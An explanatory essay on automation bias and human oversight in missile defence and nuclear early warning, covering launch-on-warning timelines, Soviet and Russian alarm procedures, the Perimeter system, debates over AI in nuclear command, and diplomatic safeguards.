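Requiring certainty before firing may have been right, even though it let a missile through. Suppose that shooting down an airliner by mistake would kill 100 people and that letting a missile pass would kill one on average. To minimise expected deaths, the pilot should fire only if the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 100/101, or about 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the threshold would be much lower for a missile heading towards a crowded city. Shooting down a missile is also risky because falling wreckage could hit people. Lidovky.cz reports that in another incident,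 the week after the three missiles fell, Polish forces held fire because of the danger to civilians.

According to UA.News, Polish forces knew where the missiles had been launched and what paths they were following, partly from Ukrainian data. If a continuous track from the launch site had counted as identification, the pilot might have been allowed to fire through cloud without seeing the missile. But the pilot would then have been relying on the tracking system, whose mistakes the visual check was meant to catch.

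### Do people add context or only ratify the machine?

One side of the debate holds that machines make human judgement more important. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that machines may be able to replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful, but that military problems rarely meet those conditions. People are therefore still needed to decide which data to collect, which predictions to make and how to act on them. *Prediction and Judgment*, in the journal *International Security*, also argues that cheaper statistical prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable.

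False alarms provide some support for this view. Petrov had an opinion about how many missiles an enemy would use to start a war, which no satellite measures. A person may also know that a neighbouring country has announced a research rocket, or that a sensor is new and unreliable. But such knowledge is useful only if it is correct. Gettysburg's crew also used context when they wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

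Critics doubt that people keep making the judgements the rules assign to them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI takes over sensing, targeting and parts of judgement. In principle, this frees people to concentrate on larger choices, but the system may already have settled most of what a person is supposed to judge by the time a request for approval arrives.

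The best-known claim that people merely approve a machine's choices concerns Lavender, Israeli software that identified suspected combatants in Gaza. Operators reportedly accepted some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the outcomes reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If Kahn and colleagues are right, giving operators more time would not have solved the problem, because the operators were correctly applying a permissive rule.

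The two positions describe different working conditions. People are most likely to improve on the software's answer when they have minutes rather than seconds, can consult a source the software has not used, and regularly learn whether their judgements were right. Air traffic controllers work in conditions close to these. People are most likely to simply approve the machine's answer when the evidence is faint, the machine has usually been right, and its answer is the first thing they see. A faster system can leave more time for checking, but commanders may be tempted to use that time to engage more targets.

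### Which displays and procedures help?

One of the simplest improvements is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged the guilt of imaginary defendants with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before judging for themselves. Judging first is only a partial remedy, because Holbrook's participants also answered first and still gave in to the robot more than half the time.

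The order of information on a screen can also bias people. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible fingerprint matches. The examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the computer's first choice. A warning display that opens with the word "missile" may similarly lead an operator to look for signs of one.

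A reviewer who can see the raw data can check the label against them, as the captain of Vincennes might have done with a live altitude display. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that the most effective designs prompt people to verify an output independently. But explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

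*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers reduced the accuracy of a trajectory-assessment AI from 100 to 60 per cent. Operators who received contextual information about the situation understood the AI's limits better, which helped them judge when to agree with it.

A general statement of reliability is less useful and can mislead. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues count this as a sign of good judgement, and in real life it often would be. But in the experiment both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, so the description didn't help the cadets spot bad advice. A percentage on a screen can mislead in the same way if it doesn't account for how rare attacks are.

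A second reviewer helps only if the reviewers do not share a source of error. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) calculated the majority answer of eight people doing a drone task in virtual reality under a heavy workload. When the AI's cue was wrong, the majority was right only 42.6 per cent of the time, worse than chance. The best individual was right 82.6 per cent of the time. All eight had seen the same wrong cue, so they mostly repeated its error. A second reviewer who sees the sensor data without the machine's label or the first reviewer's opinion would be much more independent, but would need time to reach a separate judgement.

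## Could a false detection start a nuclear war, and what stands in the way?

A false detection could start a nuclear war if leaders fired their missiles because of it before any warhead had landed. Strategists call this launch on warning. Countries keep the option because missiles in silos cannot move, so an accurate first strike might destroy them if leaders waited for proof of an attack.

### From detection to decision

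The table shows the timeline of an attack on the United States by land-based missiles that take 30 minutes to arrive. The detection times come from Global Zero. The deadline for a launch order is based on estimates in *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022), a set of slides on Russian missile warning by Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His estimates are for Russian silos, so American crews might be faster.

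| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave their silos |
| About 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust plumes |
| 2 to 5 | Officers assess the report and start calling leaders to a conference |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 22 to 26 | Leaders reach the last moment at which a launch order could save the silo missiles |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

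The deadline for ordering a launch falls four to eight minutes before impact. Postol allows two to four minutes to send and authenticate the order, one to three for crews to carry it out, and one for the missiles to clear their silos. Once both kinds of sensor had reported, leaders would therefore have seven to 16 minutes to give an order that could still save the missiles.

Russian leaders might have only a quarter to a third as much warning as American leaders. Postol estimates that radar would give them seven or eight minutes' warning of missiles from an American submarine. The radars would need about one of those minutes to work out the size and direction of the attack. Even with eight minutes, leaders would have at most three to confer, and if the launch steps went slowly, the deadline for a decision would pass before they could start.

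### How far do the two countries rely on it?

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), American officials have usually played down launch on warning and argued that retaliating after an attack leaves more time to think. The United States can wait because many of its warheads are on submarines that an enemy cannot find. It still has the ability to launch during an attack. Podvig writes in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003) that the United States sees launch on warning as the only way to save its land-based missiles.

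Podvig argues that Soviet practice was more cautious than Western analysts assumed. His post *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019) draws on notes by Gennady Khromov, an official who took part in many Soviet decisions on nuclear forces. Soviet planners distinguished launch on warning from a strike ordered after the first enemy warheads had exploded, while others were still on their way, but Western writers often confuse the two. Khromov wrote that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning, and that leaders could order the other kind of strike only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

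Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how the Soviet system would have handled an alarm:

1. The warning system graded the alarm, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. The duty officer at the General Staff connected the country's top political and military leaders by a secure network.
3. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command" from their briefcase terminals. In peacetime the launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it able to.
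4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
5. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against one.

A sunlit cloud or a research rocket might have taken the system as far as the third step, but neither could have caused the explosions needed for the fourth.

The Soviet Union had practical reasons to wait. In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars would have detected an attack too late to allow an unhurried decision. Planners also expected to have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

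The record of false alarms fits this account. On 13 January 1978 a commander at a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer processed an American missile path stored for calibration as if it were real. Neither alarm started the launch procedure. Podvig also doubts Yeltsin's statement that he used his nuclear briefcase during the 1995 alarm. No disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him the next day.

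In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the missile forces. All but one recognised the mistake, but the remaining centre put its unit on alert.

Podvig's case is persuasive for peacetime, but he admits that there is almost no documentary evidence about Soviet nuclear accidents, and much of his account comes from interviews and memoirs. The equipment would also have allowed a true launch on warning if Soviet leaders had wanted one. Even the preliminary command carried some risk, because the United States might have noticed the preparations and raised its own alert.

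Current Russian practice is harder to establish. The 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use after "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons, including aircraft, which widens the range of possible misidentifications. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to worry an attacker. He sees no reason for the basic procedure to have changed, since geography still gives Russian leaders very little time, but he says outsiders do not really know.

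Postol draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of time. He argues that powerful American missiles and poor Russian satellites have forced Russia to set up its forces to launch automatically under certain conditions. His timetable shows why Russia might want such an arrangement, but it doesn't show that Russia has one.

Postol's point about satellites is stronger. During the 1995 alarm, Russia's satellites detected no American launches. Without working satellites, a Russian commander who saw a doubtful radar track would lack that reassurance.

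Podvig argued in 2003 that commanders who know their warning system is weak rely on it less. After a fire at a control centre in 2001, Russia had no working warning satellites for almost four months. No crisis followed, but that was a calm period. Podvig also predicted that Russia would never rebuild its radar network, and it has since rebuilt much of it. The investment suggests that Russian commanders value warning more than he expected, though they could want it for preparing forces rather than for launching them early.

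### Russia's warning system in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how many Russian warning satellites work have changed repeatedly. In March 2025, Podvig counted three working satellites of the current type, called Tundra (*Space segment of Russia's early-warning system*, 2025). That December, he thought there might be only one, because the others had stopped making their usual orbit corrections (*The space segment of the Russian early-warning system*, 2025).

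Podvig partly withdrew this a few days later in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). Other satellite trackers had pointed out that four Tundras were still roughly on station and began drifting west together around September 2025, which looked like a planned move. One tracker also picked up radio activity consistent with normal operation. Podvig found this fairly convincing but still suspected that the satellites were not quite healthy. His status page for 2026, *Early warning*, lists four satellites as possibly operational. He believes four can watch all potential launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

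Postol and Podvig also disagree about what the satellites can detect. Postol infers from their elongated orbits that they look only past the Earth's edge, as the first Soviet satellites did, and so cannot watch the oceans for submarine launches. The inference is weak, because he mentions in his own slides American plans to put satellites that look down at the Earth on similar orbits. Podvig says the Tundras apparently look down too. If so, they could report a submarine launch a little before the radars did, but Russian leaders would still have only minutes to respond.

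The radars are in better condition. *Early warning* lists working radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus. The doubtful site is Armavir in southern Russia, where a Ukrainian drone attack on 23 May 2024 apparently damaged both radars. The status page lists them as operational, but Podvig writes in *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (August 2026) that nobody outside knows whether they have resumed work. The radar at Orsk was reportedly attacked three days after Armavir, with unclear results. Such attacks are themselves dangerous because Russia's doctrine also allows a nuclear response to attacks on sites that its nuclear forces depend on.

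### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried that a first strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. The system used rockets that would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to missile silos, bypassing the ordinary chain of command.

According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the Soviet Perimeter system, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, authority to launch passed to an official in a protected bunker. In Podvig's account, this could happen only if the leaders had already sent a preliminary command.

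These conditions make a mistaken launch unlikely. A large meteor could shake the ground and produce a pressure wave, but it would not produce radiation or cut off communication with the leadership, and someone would still have to send the preliminary command. Perimeter may also have made launch on warning less tempting, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths could wait.

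Soviet documents that Podvig has studied show that planners in the 1980s considered a fully automatic version, which would be switched on in a period of tension and disclosed to the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and he concludes that the system never operated that way. The abstract of *Out of the Loop* calls Perimeter an automated launch system, but the main text more accurately calls it semi-autonomous, since a person in the bunker made the final decision. It is unknown how much freedom that person had to refuse.

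Perimeter seems to have outlasted the Soviet Union. Podvig's *Blog archive* lists a post from the second half of 2026 called "Is the Dead Hand back? Well, it never went away".

### Would AI make a mistaken launch less likely?

Very few researchers want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. Most of the debate is about software that would classify sensor data or advise leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz set out both sides.

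Optimists expect AI to reduce both false alarms and misses by processing far more data in a few minutes than people can. They also hope it will give leaders more time, which matters because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could shorten the warning. A small minority go further, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own automated response system so that no enemy could hope to win by striking American command centres first.

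AI could improve accuracy more easily than it could save time. In Postol's timetable, radar tracking and assessment take about one minute, so faster classification could save no more than that. The rest of the time is spent waiting for missiles to rise above the horizon, conferring, passing on orders and launching. AI would give leaders much more time only if it recognised preparations for an attack hours or days beforehand, and evidence of such preparations is usually more ambiguous than a missile track.

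Pessimists point to the lack of training data from real attacks. A program's output can also reflect its users' fears. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and its output contributed to the Soviet decision to raise nuclear readiness during a NATO exercise in 1983. Pessimists also worry about automation bias, hacking, and machines acting too fast for anyone to correct them. In one scenario from war games run by other researchers, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network chose a nuclear attack.

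The 1983 false alarm, the pessimists' favourite example, is less apt than it seems. According to Podvig, the computer had apparently sent the warning to Petrov's superiors automatically before Petrov judged it false. Schwartz and Horowitz write instead that Petrov decided not to report it to them.

AI could be used cautiously, to look for harmless explanations of an alarm. Software could quickly compare a track with announced launches, the catalogue of orbiting debris and the position of the Sun, then show the crew any match. A wrong match might lead the crew to dismiss a real attack, but that mistake would be less disastrous for a country whose forces could survive the first strike.

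### Why a government might automate anyway

A government might automate its nuclear response to make its threats more believable, even if the system were dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Participants first read that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, without explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. In a revised version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of either.

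In September 2023, the researchers recruited 800 members of the public for the first study. About half read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

Participants found explicit threats of either kind more believable than the vague one. After an explicit threat, 56 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 35 per cent after the vague threat, and support for crossing it was 45 per cent instead of 54. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide.

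The second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The third used this milder wording in October 2024 with 117 members of the UK Parliament, who each read both versions of the nuclear threat. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence across the three studies for an advantage from automation "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not.

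The experiments measured how people react to a threat and did not test how reliable an automated system would be. Participants were also told that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government might struggle to prove. The incentive is still worrying, because a system like the fictional one would turn any false detection of a NATO missile or aircraft into a nuclear launch, during a conventional war in which many real missiles and aircraft would be flying.

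### What the rules require

No treaty requires a human decision before nuclear use. Governments have instead made national commitments and political statements.

| Measure | What it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French commitments to human control, 2022 | National policy, which later governments can change | How much people may rely on AI when they assess a warning |
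| US defence law, December 2024 | US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision | AI in detection and advice |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Political agreement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Checks on compliance, and the path from sensor to decision |
| United Nations General Assembly resolutions | Nothing, since they are recommendations | Whether nuclear-armed states will comply |
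| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | The department's own autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | How much human judgement is "appropriate" |

In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Informing a president should include assessing a missile warning. The statement with China is narrower and covers only the decision itself, so a leader who approved a launch because of a false AI warning would have complied with it. Russia has made no comparable public commitment.

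United Nations resolutions on military AI have drawn wide support, but little from the two states with the most nuclear weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and Russia was one of three that voted against it. In late 2025, well over 100 countries supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia both opposed it.

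Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive waives that review for certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Systems like Patriot can therefore still fire automatically unless someone stops them.

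Missile defence also exposes a gap in the nuclear commitments. *Early warning* lists 68 interceptors around Moscow, of a type that Soviet engineers designed to carry nuclear warheads. It is not publicly certain what they carry now. If one had a nuclear warhead and fired automatically at a false target, it could explode over Russia. The Soviet procedure treated a nuclear explosion there as confirmation of an attack.

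### Safeguards between states and within them

**Advance notice of launches** can help crews identify objects that sensors detect correctly but crews cannot otherwise explain, such as the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Giving notice has few drawbacks, although it helps the other side observe the test. It does not prevent false alarms caused by clouds, debris or faulty chips, and it fails if nobody passes it to the radar crew. Crews also cannot assume that an announced launch is harmless, because an attacker could announce one as cover.

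**Shared warning data** could expose an error that affects only one country's sensors. American satellite data would be especially useful to Russia when its own satellites are not working. American and Russian officers watched missile-warning data together in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, when both governments feared computer failures. The two governments agreed that year to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Sharing might reveal what each side's sensors can and cannot detect, and it works worst when the two countries suspect each other, since Russia would have little reason to believe American data showing no American attack. Sharing would be more useful for identifying a meteor or a launch by a third country.

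**Hotlines** help leaders explain an accident. A 1971 agreement also requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at once if their warning systems detect unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. Hotlines are cheap, but a denial is weak evidence, because a country that had attacked would probably deny it too. They also help only if someone uses them promptly. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge the mistake publicly.

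**Forces that can survive an attack** protect against false detections of any cause, because leaders can wait to find out whether anything explodes. They are the strongest of these safeguards and the most expensive. Khromov said that hardening Soviet missiles in the 1980s so that they could launch during an attack cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s. Submarines are hard to find, but they can have accidents, and the Soviet Union lost three at sea with 25 nuclear weapons aboard. Leaders or their deputies must also survive and be able to send orders, a problem that led to Perimeter.

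**Slower or reversible first responses** limit the damage a false alarm can cause before someone corrects it. Leaders can recall a bomber after takeoff but not a ballistic missile after launch. The Soviet preliminary command is another example, because it prepared a launch without ordering one. With a slower response, however, some silo missiles might be destroyed before leaders decided to use them, and an adversary might mistake even a reversible step for preparation to attack.

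Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, proposed that the American and Russian presidents jointly give up launch on warning and stop practising it in exercises. Neither side could fully verify the promise, because leaders could still order a launch on warning while their missiles were ready to fire. It would be easier to observe whether the exercises had stopped, and crews who no longer rehearsed a launch on warning would probably be slower to carry one out.
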